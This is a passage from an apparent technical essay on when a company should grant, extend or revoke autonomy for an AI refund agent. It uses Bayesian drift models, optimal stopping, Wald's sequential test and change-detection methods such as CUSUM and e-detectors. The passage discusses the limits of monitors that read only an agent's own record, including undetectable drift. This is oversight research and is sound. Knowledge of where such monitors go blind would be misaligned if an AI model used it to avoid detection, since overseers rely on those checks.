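The company can raise the ceiling by slowing the drift, for instance by keeping the same model version for longer, or by gathering evidence faster. Drift often depends on how much time passes, not on how many refunds the desk handles, so a busy desk collects more evidence between changes than a quiet one. If drift occurs once every two months, a desk that handles 20 refunds a day has a ceiling of about 7%. It would need to handle just over 70 a day before a clean record could justify autonomy.

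Another way to gather evidence faster is to record minor errors as well as harmful ones. Suppose a good agent makes a minor error in one task out of 100 and a degraded agent in one out of 20. A good agent's record of minor errors would then provide about 37 times as much evidence per task as its record of harmful ones. This helps only if minor errors become more common when harmful ones do.

Lower stakes don't change the ceiling, but they reduce the belief needed to justify autonomy. If a harmful error cost $2,000 instead of $3,000, the break-even belief would be 56%, and a clean record could justify autonomy if drift happened less than once in 2,500 tasks. If an error cost less than $1,000, autonomy would pay even with a degraded agent.

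A long record without failures can also become weaker evidence for a reason unrelated to drift. Salako and Muhammad considered an assessor who is unsure whether successive results are independent. As the failure-free record grows, the assessor's worst-case confidence first rises and then falls towards zero. A very long run without failures may mean only that conditions stayed easy, in which case a monitor with an unacceptable failure rate could also have produced it.

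### Windows and forgetting

Many systems handle drift more simply, by dropping or discounting old evidence. A window counts only the most recent tasks, as AWS's score does with an agent's last 50 actions. Exponential forgetting multiplies the weight of all earlier evidence by a factor g, slightly below 1, with each new task, whether or not the company learns that task's result. A result from k tasks ago has a weight of g^k, and the weights add up to at most 1/(1 − g), which is the effective sample size. With g = 0.99, the record never counts for more than 100 tasks, even if the agent has completed a million.

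*An analysis of the exponential decay principle in probabilistic trust models* (ElSalamouny, Krukow and Sassone, 2009) shows how forgetting changes an estimate that starts from the uniform prior. After five successes in a row, the estimated chance of another success is 86% without forgetting and 75% with a forgetting factor of 0.5. If the next attempt fails, the first estimate drops to 75% and the second to just under 50%.

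The discounted estimate responds faster to change, but it can never become very certain. With a discount factor of 0.9, a value tried in simulations of one reputation system, it is at best about as certain as the ordinary method is after eight observations.

A factor closer to 1 makes the record less noisy but gives more weight to old results. To pass the 9,000-task test, the refund company needs an effective sample of 9,000 tasks, which requires a factor of about 0.9999. If drift happens once in 60,000 tasks, an agent that was good at the start of a 9,000-task window has a 14% chance of degrading before the end, and the record will then mix results from before and after the change. Shortening the window to 1,000 tasks lowers this risk to under 2%. But a degraded agent has a 37% chance of completing 1,000 tasks without a harmful error, so the shorter record is much weaker evidence.

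One published rule sets g to 1 − 1/m, where m is roughly the number of observations over which behaviour stays the same. ElSalamouny and colleagues point out that the rule comes with no method for estimating m. *A Probabilistic Approach for Maintaining Trust Based on Evidence* (2014) similarly criticises fixed discount factors in general for needing manual tuning.

When no new evidence arrives, forgetting gradually returns the company to its starting prior, while the two-state model makes the company increasingly sure that the agent has degraded. Forgetting is therefore better suited to drift that may go in either direction, and the two-state model to damage that lasts until someone repairs it.

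### After a known change

Some changes are known in advance, such as a new model version or the agent's move to a new market. The company can restart the agent's record, keep all of it or carry over part of it. Feng and colleagues propose the strictest approach, autonomy certificates that a change can invalidate.

The two-state model treats a known change, such as an update, as a large amount of drift at a single moment. If the update has probability c of degrading a good agent, and we ignore the chance that it repairs a degraded one, it lowers the belief that the agent is good from b to (1 − c)b. If the belief was 98%, autonomy is still worthwhile as long as c is below about 25%. If c is 50%, the belief drops to 49%, and the agent needs about 1,270 clean refunds under review to bring it back to break-even.

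Starting over thus takes little more than a day of review, but only because the company knows the two possible error rates. Otherwise, it would have to repeat the nine-day test after every update, and could never finish the test if the provider updated the model every week.

Statisticians can carry over part of an old record by using a power prior. They raise the likelihood of the old data to a power w between 0 (discard the old record) and 1 (keep all of it), so each old task counts as a fraction w of a new one. Clinical trial researchers can borrow evidence from old control groups in the same way. It is hard to justify a value for w before the new version has a record of its own.

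*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* instead derives the value of the old record from beliefs that an assessor can defend. In its example, a driverless car that has operated in a city during autumn and winter starts to operate there in spring and summer. The assessor holds three beliefs:

- an 80% belief that the car fails in at most 1 in 10,000 traffic scenarios in the old season
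- the same belief about the new season
- a 90% belief that the car is no more likely to fail in the new season than in the old

The last belief rests on data such as weather statistics, which show that adverse scenarios make up 9% of driving in the new season, down from 14% in the old one. Conservative Bayesian inference then gives the worst-case confidence that the failure rate in the new season is at most 1 in 1,000.

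According to the paper, 1,000 clean scenarios from the old season can replace about 120 from the new one. Further old evidence adds less and less, because it cannot remove the doubt about whether the new season is as safe as the old one. The paper reports that, after 200 clean scenarios in the new season, the 1,000 old ones raise worst-case confidence from 84% to 90%. The 90% looks too high for a worst case, because at least one prior fits all three beliefs and gives only 85%.

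An exchange rate of 120 for 1,000 corresponds to a power prior with w = 0.12. If the same rate applied to the refund agent, 9,000 old clean refunds would count as 1,080, which is almost enough to get from even odds to break-even. But the discount also applies to errors, so an old harmful error would divide the odds by only 1.3 instead of 10. The example also provides little information about the most common change to an AI agent, a new model, because the car's software stays the same and the paper leaves updates to future work.

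### When the record cannot show drift

All these calculations assume that a task without a recorded error really had none. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Ineliminable Anchor*, argue that it may be impossible to certify from a system's own record that the system has not drifted. They use "drift" to mean a departure from the goal that a person or institution has set, rather than a change in the error rate.

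Their example is a coding agent that must update a particular online service. The agent can reach the service only through an alias, a name that another system translates into an address. Suppose the alias may point to the wrong service, and that both services would return exactly the same responses. A successful run and a failed run then leave identical records. A monitor that reads only the record has to give both runs the same verdict, so it is wrong about one of them. Adding more monitors does not help if they all read the same record.

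The logic is sound, but the conclusion depends on two such runs being possible. Li and colleagues accept that an assessor has to establish this for each deployment, and that reliable information about the service's identity would remove the problem. Their result also concerns certification that is never wrong, and they accept that a monitor can still give useful statistical guarantees if it has correct labels for a sample of cases and sound assumptions about the rest.

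They also prove that no algorithm can decide, for every possible program, whether that program will keep its goal forever. This matters less for how fast to change an agent's autonomy, because a company can grant autonomy for a limited period and then check the agent again.

If a customer at a refund desk forges a claim well enough, the agent's log looks the same as it would for a genuine claim. The company can discover the error only from outside the log, for example when an auditor asks the warehouse whether the goods came back.

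In practice, only some harmful errors come to light. If that fraction is q, each clean task provides proportionally less evidence, and the ceiling on belief becomes 1 − a/(0.0009q). With drift once in 60,000 tasks, the ceiling is 96% if q is one half and 81% if q is one tenth. It falls below the break-even belief if q is less than about 7%. Li and colleagues describe a case equivalent to q = 0, where a clean record provides no evidence and the belief can only fall.

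For work that people can check only by sampling, Li and colleagues recommend regular audits with reliable labels. If auditors trace a random tenth of all refunds back to the customer and the warehouse, and recognise every error they examine, the company will learn of at least a tenth of harmful errors on average. At $1 per refund checked, this would cost $100 a day, compared with $1,000 to review every refund.

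## When to grant autonomy: optimal stopping

Once the refund company is more than 74% sure that its agent is good, it gains on average by letting the agent handle the next task alone. Waiting may still be better, because another day of review could expose a degraded agent before the company relies on it. Choosing between acting now and paying for more evidence is an optimal stopping problem.

### Working backwards from the last day

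*Optimal Stopping and Applications* defines an *optimal stopping* problem by a sequence of observations whose probabilities the decision maker knows and a reward for stopping after each possible sequence. After each observation, the decision maker either stops and takes the reward or continues to the next observation. The task is to find the stopping rule with the highest expected reward, where the rule can use only the observations made so far.

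If the problem has a last step, backward induction solves it. Hill (2009), in *Knowing When to Stop*, explains the method with a die. Suppose a player may roll up to three times, can stop after any roll, and wins as many gold coins as the last roll shows. The third roll is worth 3.5 coins on average, so the player should keep only a 4, 5 or 6 on the second roll. With two rolls left, the player can therefore expect 4.25 coins, so the player should keep only a 5 or a 6 on the first roll.

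The refund company can reason in the same way. Suppose a new model will replace its agent in three days. The company can grant autonomy on any of the three mornings, but cannot withdraw it afterwards.

1. On the last morning, further evidence would come too late to be useful, so the company grants autonomy if its belief is above the break-even 74%.
2. On the second morning, it compares two days of autonomy with a day of review followed by the best choice on the last morning. It should grant only if its belief is above 81%.
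3. On the first morning, the same comparison over three days gives 85%.

With a belief of 80% on the first morning, granting autonomy immediately would gain the company $160 a day on average, or $480 over the three days. Reviewing for a day first is worth more, about $720 on average. The day has an 80% chance of passing without an error, which would raise the belief to 91% and make the remaining two days of autonomy worth about $900. If the reviewer stops an error, the company keeps reviewing and gains nothing.

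### Wald's sequential test

Backward induction becomes laborious when a problem has thousands of steps. During the Second World War, Abraham Wald developed a much simpler rule for military and industrial decisions. *Sequential Method of Sampling for Deciding Between 2 Courses of Action* (Wald, 1945) describes how the investigator first decides what risk of each mistake is acceptable, then collects cases until the evidence is strong enough to choose between the two courses of action.

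The rule is called the sequential probability ratio test. Suppose the refund company accepts a 1% chance of granting autonomy to a degraded agent and a 10% chance of refusing a good one. The test then works as follows:

1. Set an upper limit of 0.90/0.01 = 90 and a lower limit of 0.10/0.99, or about 0.101.
2. Start with a likelihood ratio of 1.
3. Multiply the ratio by about 1.0009 after each clean refund and by one tenth after each harmful error.
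4. Grant autonomy if the ratio reaches 90, refuse it if the ratio falls to 0.101, and otherwise review another refund.

An agent that makes no errors reaches the upper limit after about 5,000 refunds, because the natural logarithm of 90 is about 4.5 and each clean refund adds 0.0009 to the logarithm of the ratio. An error in the first 11 or so refunds ends the test at once. Each error that doesn't end the test lengthens it by about 2,560 refunds. If the first error comes after 1,000 clean refunds, the ratio drops from about 2.5 to 0.25, and the agent fails if it makes another error in the next 1,570 or so refunds.

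Wald and Wolfowitz (1948) proved in *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test* that no other test with error risks as low needs fewer observations on average, whichever of the two hypotheses is true. The lecture notes *The sequential probability ratio test* (2003) call this unexpectedly strong, since one might have expected that accepting a longer trial for good agents could shorten the trial for degraded ones. The theorem requires exactly two hypotheses, each of which fixes all the probabilities, and independent observations that come from the same distribution throughout.

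To estimate the average length of the test, Wald divided the average final logarithm of the ratio by the logarithm's average change per observation. For a good agent, the final logarithm averages 0.9 × 4.50 − 0.1 × 2.29 = 3.82, and each refund adds an average of 0.00067, which gives about 5,700 refunds. For a degraded agent, the figures are −2.22 and −0.0014, which give about 1,600 refunds.

These estimates ignore overshoot, the distance by which the ratio passes a limit. Overshoot is negligible at the upper limit, which the ratio approaches in tiny steps, but large at the lower one, because a single error divides the ratio by ten. A calculation that includes overshoot gives averages of about 6,300 refunds for a good agent and 2,400 for a degraded one. It also shows that the test refuses only 4% of good agents, fewer than the company planned. The test grants autonomy to 1.1% of degraded agents,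 slightly more than planned, but an upper limit of 100 would guarantee at most 1%.

A fixed-length test would need about 8,400 refunds to keep that risk at 1%. It would allow two errors and pass 95% of good agents. The sequential test therefore saves about two days when the agent is good and six when it is degraded.

The saving depends on the two hypotheses being right. An agent that makes one harmful error in 2,000 tasks fits neither. It would lose the company 50 cents per unattended refund, yet it has a 23% chance of passing. A company that is unsure of the possible error rates should therefore combine the test with the more cautious methods for unknown rates, even though they take longer.

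The other conditions are also doubtful for AI agents. In *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, Xie (2026) points out that each prompt may depend on earlier answers, that model updates can change behaviour, and that people look at the results repeatedly before they decide. Xie recommends "anytime-valid" methods, whose guarantees hold no matter when the user stops.

The likelihood ratio can provide such a guarantee. If the agent is degraded, the ratio has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100, however often the company checks it and however long the trial lasts. This holds even when tasks depend on one another, provided the company calculates the probability of each result given the earlier ones. Knowing those probabilities is much harder than applying the rule.

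*E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probabilities from past results. Its method tests a single run of an agent, such as an attempt to solve a problem in several steps, and stops the run if it is likely to fail. A separate model scores each step. The method uses a few hundred earlier runs with known outcomes to learn how the scores of successful and failed runs differ, and sets a limit that seldom stops a run that would have succeeded. On one dataset, the agent kept up to 90% of its original accuracy while using 80% of the tokens, the units of text a model processes. A company could use the same approach to decide how much autonomy to give an agent, but it would need records from agents already known to be good or degraded.

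### How long the decision will last

Wald's test takes the two risks as given, but a 1% chance of a bad grant matters much more if the grant will last a year than a week. Medical statisticians have studied this problem since 1963, when Francis Anscombe proposed a simple model. A fixed number of patients, called the horizon, will each receive one of two treatments. Doctors first treat patients in pairs, giving each member of a pair a different treatment. They then stop the trial and give everyone else the treatment that looks better. One patient in every pair gets the worse treatment, but stopping the trial too soon may mean that everyone who remains gets it.

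Anscombe's stopping rule uses the p-value, the probability of seeing a difference at least this large in one direction if the treatments were equally good. Doctors stop the trial when the p-value falls to half the fraction of the total possible information collected so far. Chernoff and Petkau (1979), in *Sequential Medical Trials Involving Paired Data*, computed the best possible rule and found that Anscombe's performs almost as well. In the cases they tabulated, the best rule's expected loss was between 94% and 100% of the expected loss under Anscombe's.

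Early in a trial, and with little prior knowledge, the best rule is to stop when the p-value roughly equals the share of all patients treated so far. *Anscombe's Model for Sequential Clinical Trials Revisited* (Jobjörnsson and Christensen, 2017) applies this rule to a regulator's decisions about two diseases. After a trial of 1,000 patients for a disease that affects 100 million, the regulator should require a p-value below 1 in 100,000. After a trial of 100 patients for a disease that affects 100,000, 1 in 1,000 is enough. The usual requirement of two successful trials amounts to about 1 in 1,600 in both cases, which is too lenient for the common disease and too strict for the rare one.

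If doctors have to fix the length of the trial in advance, the best length grows with the square root of the horizon, so four times as many future patients justify a trial twice as long. Chernoff and Petkau credit the formula for Anscombe's model to Theodore Colton, who also published in 1963. In *Determination of the optimal sample size for a clinical trial* (2016), Stallard, Miller and colleagues extended the rule to many other kinds of outcome. In one of their examples, 100 patients have a disease that the standard treatment cures half the time, and every cure rate for the new treatment is equally likely. Doctors should try the new treatment on nine patients before they choose a treatment for the rest.

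Sometimes it is better not to run a trial. In an example from *Value of information methods to design a clinical trial*, a treatment that already looks promising should go straight into use if fewer than 3,000 patients will ever need it.

The refund company can use the same reasoning to choose its own limit. It never has to refuse autonomy for good, because review is its normal way of working and it can simply carry on. Suppose it starts from even odds and grants autonomy when the odds that the agent is good reach R to 1. A good agent takes about ln(R)/0.00067 refunds to get there, and each one costs the company $0.70 in unnecessary review. A degraded agent has a chance of 1/R of ever getting there, after which it loses $2 on every remaining refund. The total expected loss is smallest when

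R ≈ 2.9 + (refunds remaining after the grant)/520

The 2.9 is the break-even odds, which are enough to grant autonomy when almost no work remains. The approximation is most accurate when the agent will be used for much longer than the trial lasts.

| Time until the agent is replaced | Odds required | Belief required | Clean refunds needed from even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 14 to 1 | 94% | 3,000 |
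| 30 days | 49 to 1 | 98% | 4,300 |
| 60 days | 105 to 1 | 99.1% | 5,200 |
| 1 year | 680 to 1 | 99.9% | 7,200 |

When the horizon is already long, doubling it adds only about 770 clean refunds to the number required. This number grows much more slowly than the square-root growth in Colton's formula because one of the refund agent's two possible error rates is ten times the other, while two treatments may differ by an amount so small that only a very large trial would detect it.

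The company usually doesn't know when the next model will arrive. Stallard and colleagues show that if a replacement is equally likely to arrive at any moment, the company can use the expected number of tasks before it arrives as the horizon. That expected number doesn't shrink as the trial goes on, so there is no reason to relax the standard of evidence. Jobjörnsson and Christensen prove that the best limit on the evidence then stays constant, as in Wald's test, for a version of Anscombe's model in which doctors know how much the treatments differ but not which is better.

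Drift also shortens the horizon, because a trial's result is useful only until the agent changes. If the agent drifts once in 60,000 tasks on average and the company gets no news of errors, the probability that an agent known to be good today is still good falls to the break-even level after 18 days, and the permission should expire then. If the company left the permission in force for more than about 38,000 tasks, the expected losses after the agent changed would exceed the expected gains before it changed.

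With an 18-day limit, a mistaken grant lasts 18 days even if the agent stays in use for a year, so the evidence required lies between the first two rows of the table. This is fortunate because belief cannot exceed 98% at this drift rate, which is too low to meet the requirements in the last two rows.

### Waiting as an option

Economists reached similar conclusions by studying investments that cannot be undone. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered whether to develop a natural area. Because development is permanent, preserving the area has extra value when more information is on the way, since it can still be developed later. In *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, Pindyck gives two conditions for waiting to have this value, which are that the investor cannot recover the money and is able to delay.

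According to *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (Bernanke, 1980), a firm should invest only when the cost of delaying the project exceeds the expected value of the information gained by waiting. The 1983 journal version introduced the "bad news principle", which says that only possible bad news makes waiting worthwhile, because the firm would have wanted to invest anyway if the news turned out to be good.

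The refund agent shows why. Suppose that one more day of review would reveal the agent's true state, and that a grant would last H days and be irrevocable. An immediate grant is worth 700bH − 2,000(1 − b)H dollars, and waiting a day is worth 700b(H − 1). The difference in favour of waiting is

2,000(1 − b)H − 700b

The gains from a good agent after the first day are the same whether the company waits or not. The advantage of waiting is therefore the expected loss it avoids if the agent is degraded, minus the expected gain from one day of work if the agent is good. With a 98% belief that the agent is good and a 30-day grant, waiting is worth about $500 more. With a 10-day grant, the company should grant autonomy immediately. A larger gain from a good agent would affect the decision only by making the lost day more valuable. *More on Bernanke's “Bad News Principle”* makes the related point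 that the level of profit at which firms invest may stay the same when only the range of high profits changes.

*The Effect of Uncertainty on Investment* tested whether American manufacturers behave this way and found that greater uncertainty went with lower investment, as theories of irreversible investment predict.

Technology-adoption models apply optimal stopping to new products. In 1985 Kevin McCardle modelled a firm that pays for information about a technology until it either adopts or rejects it. In 2009 Canan Ulu and James Smith extended the analysis to more general kinds of belief and evidence. With an AI agent, another reason to wait is that its successor may be better.

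This matters most when adoption has a fixed cost. Suppose the company must spend $10,000 to rearrange its refund desk for this agent, and another $10,000 for the next one. A good agent would repay that in just over 14 days. If the trial takes six days and the next model is due in 20, that leaves only 14 days of use, so the company should skip this agent even if it is sure the agent is good. If the new arrangements would also serve the next model, the company has much less reason to skip this one. A better model is nearly always on its way, and a company that keeps waiting for the next one gives up $700 a day.

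### When reversibility justifies an earlier grant

A company can usually take back an agent's permission, whereas it can't easily undo an investment in a factory. If waiting is valuable because a decision can't be undone, the company should grant autonomy earlier when it can revoke it, but only if it would learn about a mistake quickly and could tolerate the harm done in the meantime.

Suppose again that one more day of review would reveal the agent's state. Without review, the company would find out only after D days, and would then revoke the permission if necessary. Granting now instead of tomorrow gains $700 if the agent is good and loses 2,000 × D dollars if it is degraded. The company should grant now if its belief is above

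2,000D/(2,000D + 700)

If D is one day, the required belief is the ordinary break-even belief of 74%. Waiting then has no extra value, and the company can treat autonomy as an experiment with no hidden downside. But the required belief rises to 90% if D is three days, 95% if it is a week and 99% if it is a month. A permission that the company can revoke at any time is therefore almost as risky as a permanent one if nobody would notice a reason to revoke it.

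Autonomy tends to slow the detection of errors. A reviewer sees an error immediately, but a customer who was wrongly paid has no reason to report it. If auditors check a random tenth of unattended refunds, they will take ten days on average to find their first error by a degraded agent, and the company needs to be about 97% confident that the agent is reliable before it stops full review.

This is the reverse of a classic stopping problem, the one-armed bandit, in which doctors choose between a new treatment and a standard one with a known cure rate. Once the standard treatment is the best choice, it remains the best choice, because using it provides no new information about the alternative. For the refund company, the cautious option provides the most information. A refusal of autonomy can therefore be temporary, while autonomy granted without audits may last only because the company collects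 no evidence against it.

Delay also changes how a trial should work. Chick, Forster and Pertile (2016), in *A Bayesian Decision-Theoretic Model of Sequential Experimentation with Delayed Response*, studied medical trials in which the outcome appears some time after treatment. The best choice may be a sequential trial, a fixed-size trial or no trial, depending on the length of the delay and the initial belief. If harmful refunds came to light only after 30 days, a degraded agent would have made about 30 errors, at a cost of $90,000, before anyone discovered the first, so stopping it then would save little.

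The case for granting autonomy earlier is even weaker when revoking it is costly. Abel and Eberly, in *A Unified Model of Investment Under Uncertainty*, study firms that can sell equipment only for less than they paid. The refund company would be in a similar position if it dismissed its reviewers and later had to hire and train new ones.

Revoking a permission does not undo what the agent has already done. A degraded agent will probably make a harmful error on its first day without review. The company can absorb a mistaken $3,000 refund and resume review the next morning, but it cannot recover a deleted customer database that has no backup, even if it detects the deletion immediately. It should keep reviewing irreversible actions, however easily it could revoke the permission, unless it can make the actions reversible or has strong enough evidence to justify granting the permission even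 if it could never revoke it.

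## When to revoke autonomy: detecting a change

Wald's test assumes that the agent stays in one state throughout. But once the company has granted autonomy, a good agent may degrade at any moment, and it keeps issuing refunds while the evidence comes in. Statisticians call the problem of detecting such a change quickest change detection. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) describes the aim as the shortest detection delay for a tolerated rate of false alarms. The usual measure of that rate is the average number of tasks between false alarms while the agent's reliability stays the same.

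### Page's running score

In 1954 E. S. Page proposed a rule that statisticians now call CUSUM, short for cumulative sum. For the refund agent it works as follows:

1. Start with a score of zero.
2. Add 2.3 after each harmful error.
3. Subtract 0.0009 after each clean refund, but never let the score fall below zero.
4. Raise the alarm when the score reaches a threshold.

The two numbers are the log-likelihood ratios from Wald's test, with the sign reversed so that evidence of degradation raises the score. With a threshold of 5.8, the alarm goes off after three errors within about 1,200 tasks, four within about 3,800, or five within about 6,300.

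The floor at zero stops a good record from delaying the alarm. Without it, a good agent's score would fall by an average of 0.00067 per task and reach about −40 after 60,000 tasks. If the agent then degraded, it would need nearly 29,000 more tasks just to bring the score back to zero, at a cost of $57,000.

In 1971 Gary Lorden judged such rules by their average delay in the worst case, over every possible moment of change and every possible record before it. He proved that CUSUM's delay approaches the best possible delay as false alarms become rarer. In 1986 George Moustakides proved that a slightly modified CUSUM is exactly optimal at any rate of false alarms. Both results assume independent tasks and known error rates before and after the change.

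Shiryaev's rule uses the belief b instead of a score and raises the alarm when b falls to a fixed level. If the drift rate and the two error rates are right, no other rule has a shorter average delay for the same probability of a false alarm. If the company waits until b has fallen to 10%, at most 10% of its alarms will be false. CUSUM is more practical for a company that cannot estimate the drift rate.

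### How long detection takes

When false alarms are very rare, the delay of the best rules is approximately

detection delay ≈ ln(average tasks between false alarms) ÷ information per task

The information per task is the average rise in the score once the agent has degraded. For the refund agent this is 0.001 × 2.3 − 0.999 × 0.0009, or about 0.0014. If the company accepts one false alarm per million tasks, the logarithm is 13.8 and the delay is about 9,900 tasks. The agent makes about ten harmful errors in that time, and autonomy costs nearly $20,000 more than review would have.

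Because of the logarithm, the company gains little by tolerating more false alarms. Ten times as many false alarms would shorten the delay by only about 1,640 tasks (2.3/0.0014).

The formula is a limit result, and here it overestimates the delay. It corresponds to a threshold of 13.8, which guarantees at least a million tasks between false alarms for any pair of error rates. For this agent, that threshold would produce a false alarm about once in three billion tasks. False alarms are so rare because the score can cross the threshold only when an error occurs, and a good agent makes only about 100 errors in a million tasks. An exact calculation gives a threshold of 5.8 and a delay of about 4,000 tasks, during which the agent makes four harmful errors that cost $8,000 in total. Allowing ten times as many false alarms cuts the delay to about 2,400 tasks, which is almost the same saving as the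 formula gives.

One false alarm per million tasks is a strict standard for an agent that drifts once every 60,000 tasks, because it allows about one false alarm for every 17 real changes.

Many organisations count errors per day or month instead, which discards information about their timing. Suppose the company revokes autonomy after any day with three harmful errors. A good agent triggers this rule about once in 6.5 million tasks, and a degraded one runs for an average of 12,500 tasks before triggering it. A CUSUM with equally rare false alarms detects the degraded agent after an average of about 5,400 tasks. Steiner and Woodall (2016), in *Debate*, warn that pooling surgeons' results over time can delay the detection of a decline. In their simulations, a CUSUM adjusted for each patient's risk detected changes much better than a popular chart that plots results case by case.

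Risk adjustment would matter at a refund desk too. If disputed claims go wrong ten times as often as simple ones, an error on a disputed claim is weaker evidence that the agent has changed. But the company may want an alarm even when the agent hasn't changed. In the earlier example, a rise in disputed claims from 5% to 30% raised the overall error rate to 1 in 2,700, which is worse than break-even. A risk-adjusted score would not reflect that rise, so the company should keep an unadjusted score as well.

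### Near misses

Collecting more information from each task shortens the delay in detecting a change much more than tolerating more false alarms does. The best source of this information may be near misses, which do no harm but arise from the same weakness as harmful errors. At a refund desk, one example is a wrong payment that a fixed rule blocks.

Suppose near misses are twenty times as common as harmful errors and increase by the same factor when an agent degrades. A good agent then has one near miss per 500 tasks, and a degraded agent has one per 50. The information per task rises about twentyfold, to 0.028, and the formula gives a delay of 490 tasks instead of 9,900. The exact calculation gives 300 instead of 4,000. A degraded agent makes an average of 0.3 harmful errors in 300 tasks, so the company would usually revoke its autonomy before it did any harm.

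In a well-known precedent from heart surgery, de Leval, Francois and colleagues (1994) analysed a cluster of failures in one surgeon's arterial switch operations on newborn babies. Such a cluster may be bad luck or a sign of declining performance. They found signs of a decline, which retraining appeared to reverse. They also explored whether near misses, such as having to put a patient back on the heart-lung machine, could serve as warning signs. *Cumulative risk adjusted mortality chart for detecting changes in death rate* reports their view that CUSUM would have exposed the excess deaths earlier.

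The link between near misses and harm needs checking. *Depicting adverse events in cardiac theatre* describes the evidence that minor events during an operation affect its outcome as suggestive. Twenty years after the original study, *Performance monitoring of the arterial switch operation* reviewed the same hospital's switch operations from 1983 to 2012 and re-examined whether near misses could stand in for failures. The refund company should also check whether its agent's near misses can stand in for harmful errors, because frequent events are not necessarily informative. If near misses only doubled when the agent degraded, from one in 500 tasks to one in 250, they would provide about half as much information as the much rarer harmful errors.

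### Errors that surface late

All these delays apply only if the company learns of each error immediately. If it learns of them 30 days later, each delay grows by 30,000 tasks, and a better detection rule can cut only a small part of the total.

Sampling also slows detection. If auditors check a random tenth of refunds, and the company still accepts one false alarm per million tasks, the delay rises from 4,000 tasks to about 24,000. If auditors also record near misses in that sample, the delay falls to about 2,200 tasks.

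Auditors can also vary the size of the sample. Xie and colleagues describe a version of Shiryaev's rule that skips observations while a change seems unlikely and resumes them when one seems more likely. For normally distributed measurements and moderate false-alarm rates, this version needed less than half as many observations, and its delay in detecting a change stayed within 10% of the full rule's.

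When true outcomes are unavailable, a company can compare the agent's recent outputs with earlier ones. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) reviews such methods for hospitals, where the correct diagnosis may be unknown when the model gives its answer. But changed outputs are weak evidence of harm. In one study the paper cites, GPT-4 chose a different answer to 25.5% of radiology exam questions when researchers repeated them several months later. That figure doesn't show whether the answers got better or worse. A company can also miss a decline if it checks only one measure of performance. Over nine years, models that predicted kidney injury kept ranking patients by risk about equally well, while the probabilities they gave became less accurate.

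### Changes of unknown size

A company rarely knows in advance how often a degraded agent will make errors. The table shows what happens if the company tunes its CUSUM to an error rate of 1 in 1,000, with a threshold of 5.8, and the agent's error rate changes to some other value.

| New error rate | Average delay in tasks | Harmful errors | Loss compared with review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 3 | $8,700 |
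| 1 in 1,000 | 4,000 | 4 | $8,000 |
| 1 in 2,000 | 12,600 | 6 | $6,300 |
| 1 in 3,000 (break-even) | 30,000 | 10 | None |

Smaller changes take much longer to detect but cause less loss per task, so the total loss varies little. For losses of this size, a CUSUM tuned to one plausible bad state is a reasonable choice. It is much less suitable for an agent whose rare errors are catastrophic, since three or four such errors may already be too many.

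Gradual decline delays detection further. On average, this score rises only once the error rate exceeds 1 in 2,560. If the rate climbs steadily from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 over 60 days, autonomy stops being worthwhile after about 16 days, but the score doesn't begin to rise on average until about day 19. Guan and colleagues report a study in which models that predicted deaths in hospital remained effective for more than a year after training but slowly got worse.

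A detector can allow for different sizes of change by calculating the score for every possible new error rate and using the highest, which usually requires storing and reprocessing past results. Another option is to average several detectors, each tuned to a different error rate.

*E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2022) gives a general way to build such detectors with a guaranteed limit on false alarms. One example tracks the total value of a series of bets. Before each refund, a gambler stakes a new dollar on the claim that the agent has degraded. Every open bet then grows tenfold if the refund is a harmful error and shrinks by 0.09% if it is clean. If the agent is good, these are fair bets, so after n refunds their expected total value is n dollars. An e-detector is any running total whose expected value, while nothing has changed, is at most the expected number of observations so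 far, whatever rule decides when to stop.

The company raises the alarm when the total reaches $1 million. Since the expected total at that moment cannot exceed the expected number of refunds, a good agent must complete at least a million refunds on average before a false alarm. The proof requires only that a good agent's chance of an error on the next task is at most 1 in 10,000, whatever has happened before. Tasks need not be independent and the error rate need not be exact, but clustered errors break this condition.

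For the refund agent, this detector has a delay of just over 5,000 tasks. A CUSUM that applied the same $1 million limit to the most valuable single bet, instead of the total, would need nearly 10,000. Shin and colleagues warn that the limit can be very conservative for CUSUM and recommend using the total when the company cannot calculate a tighter threshold.

An average of e-detectors is also an e-detector, so the company could average three, tuned to error rates of 1 in 100, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000, and keep the same guarantee. If the new rate were 1 in 1,000, the combination would take at most about 800 tasks longer on average to detect the change than the detector tuned to that rate.

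Shin and colleagues tested their method on the Cleveland Cavaliers, a basketball team whose results improved after LeBron James returned in 2014. They assumed only that no game was decided by more than 80 points, and limited false alarms to one per 1,000 games. The method raised an alarm during the 2014–15 season.

An e-detector still needs a description of the good state. *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) points to a related method for detecting a change from any average to any other. *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026) extends e-detectors to cases where the possible states before and after the change overlap. A company faces much the same overlap when its new agent has no settled error rate.

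### Monitors for AI agents

Xie, who co-wrote the 2021 survey, proposes applying these methods to language models in use. The operator records each interaction as a prompt, a response and any later feedback, and reduces it to a score for some property, such as reliability or safety. The operator then applies a detection rule to the series of scores. If the rule raises an alarm, the operator may respond with recalibration, an audit, human review, a switch to a fallback or the suspension of a single feature. The operator may also have to suspend and rebuild earlier guarantees about the system's accuracy. Xie reports no experiments, but several recent studies test parts of the proposal.

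The closest thing to a rule for revoking autonomy comes from research on when to retire an agent's memories. An agent can save a solution and reuse it without repeating the reasoning, but the saved answer becomes wrong when the facts change. Existing systems often count successes and failures equally to decide when to retire a memory. *Many Steps into One* (Zhou, Rong and colleagues, 2026) proves that any such counter with a floor is a CUSUM change detector, though usually one tuned to detect the wrong change.

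Their theorem describes three cases, depending on what a badly weighted score does on average after the change:

- If it rises, the delay grows with the logarithm of the time between false alarms, as it does for a well-tuned CUSUM.
- If it stays level, the delay grows with the square of that logarithm.
- If it falls, the delay grows as a power of the time between false alarms.

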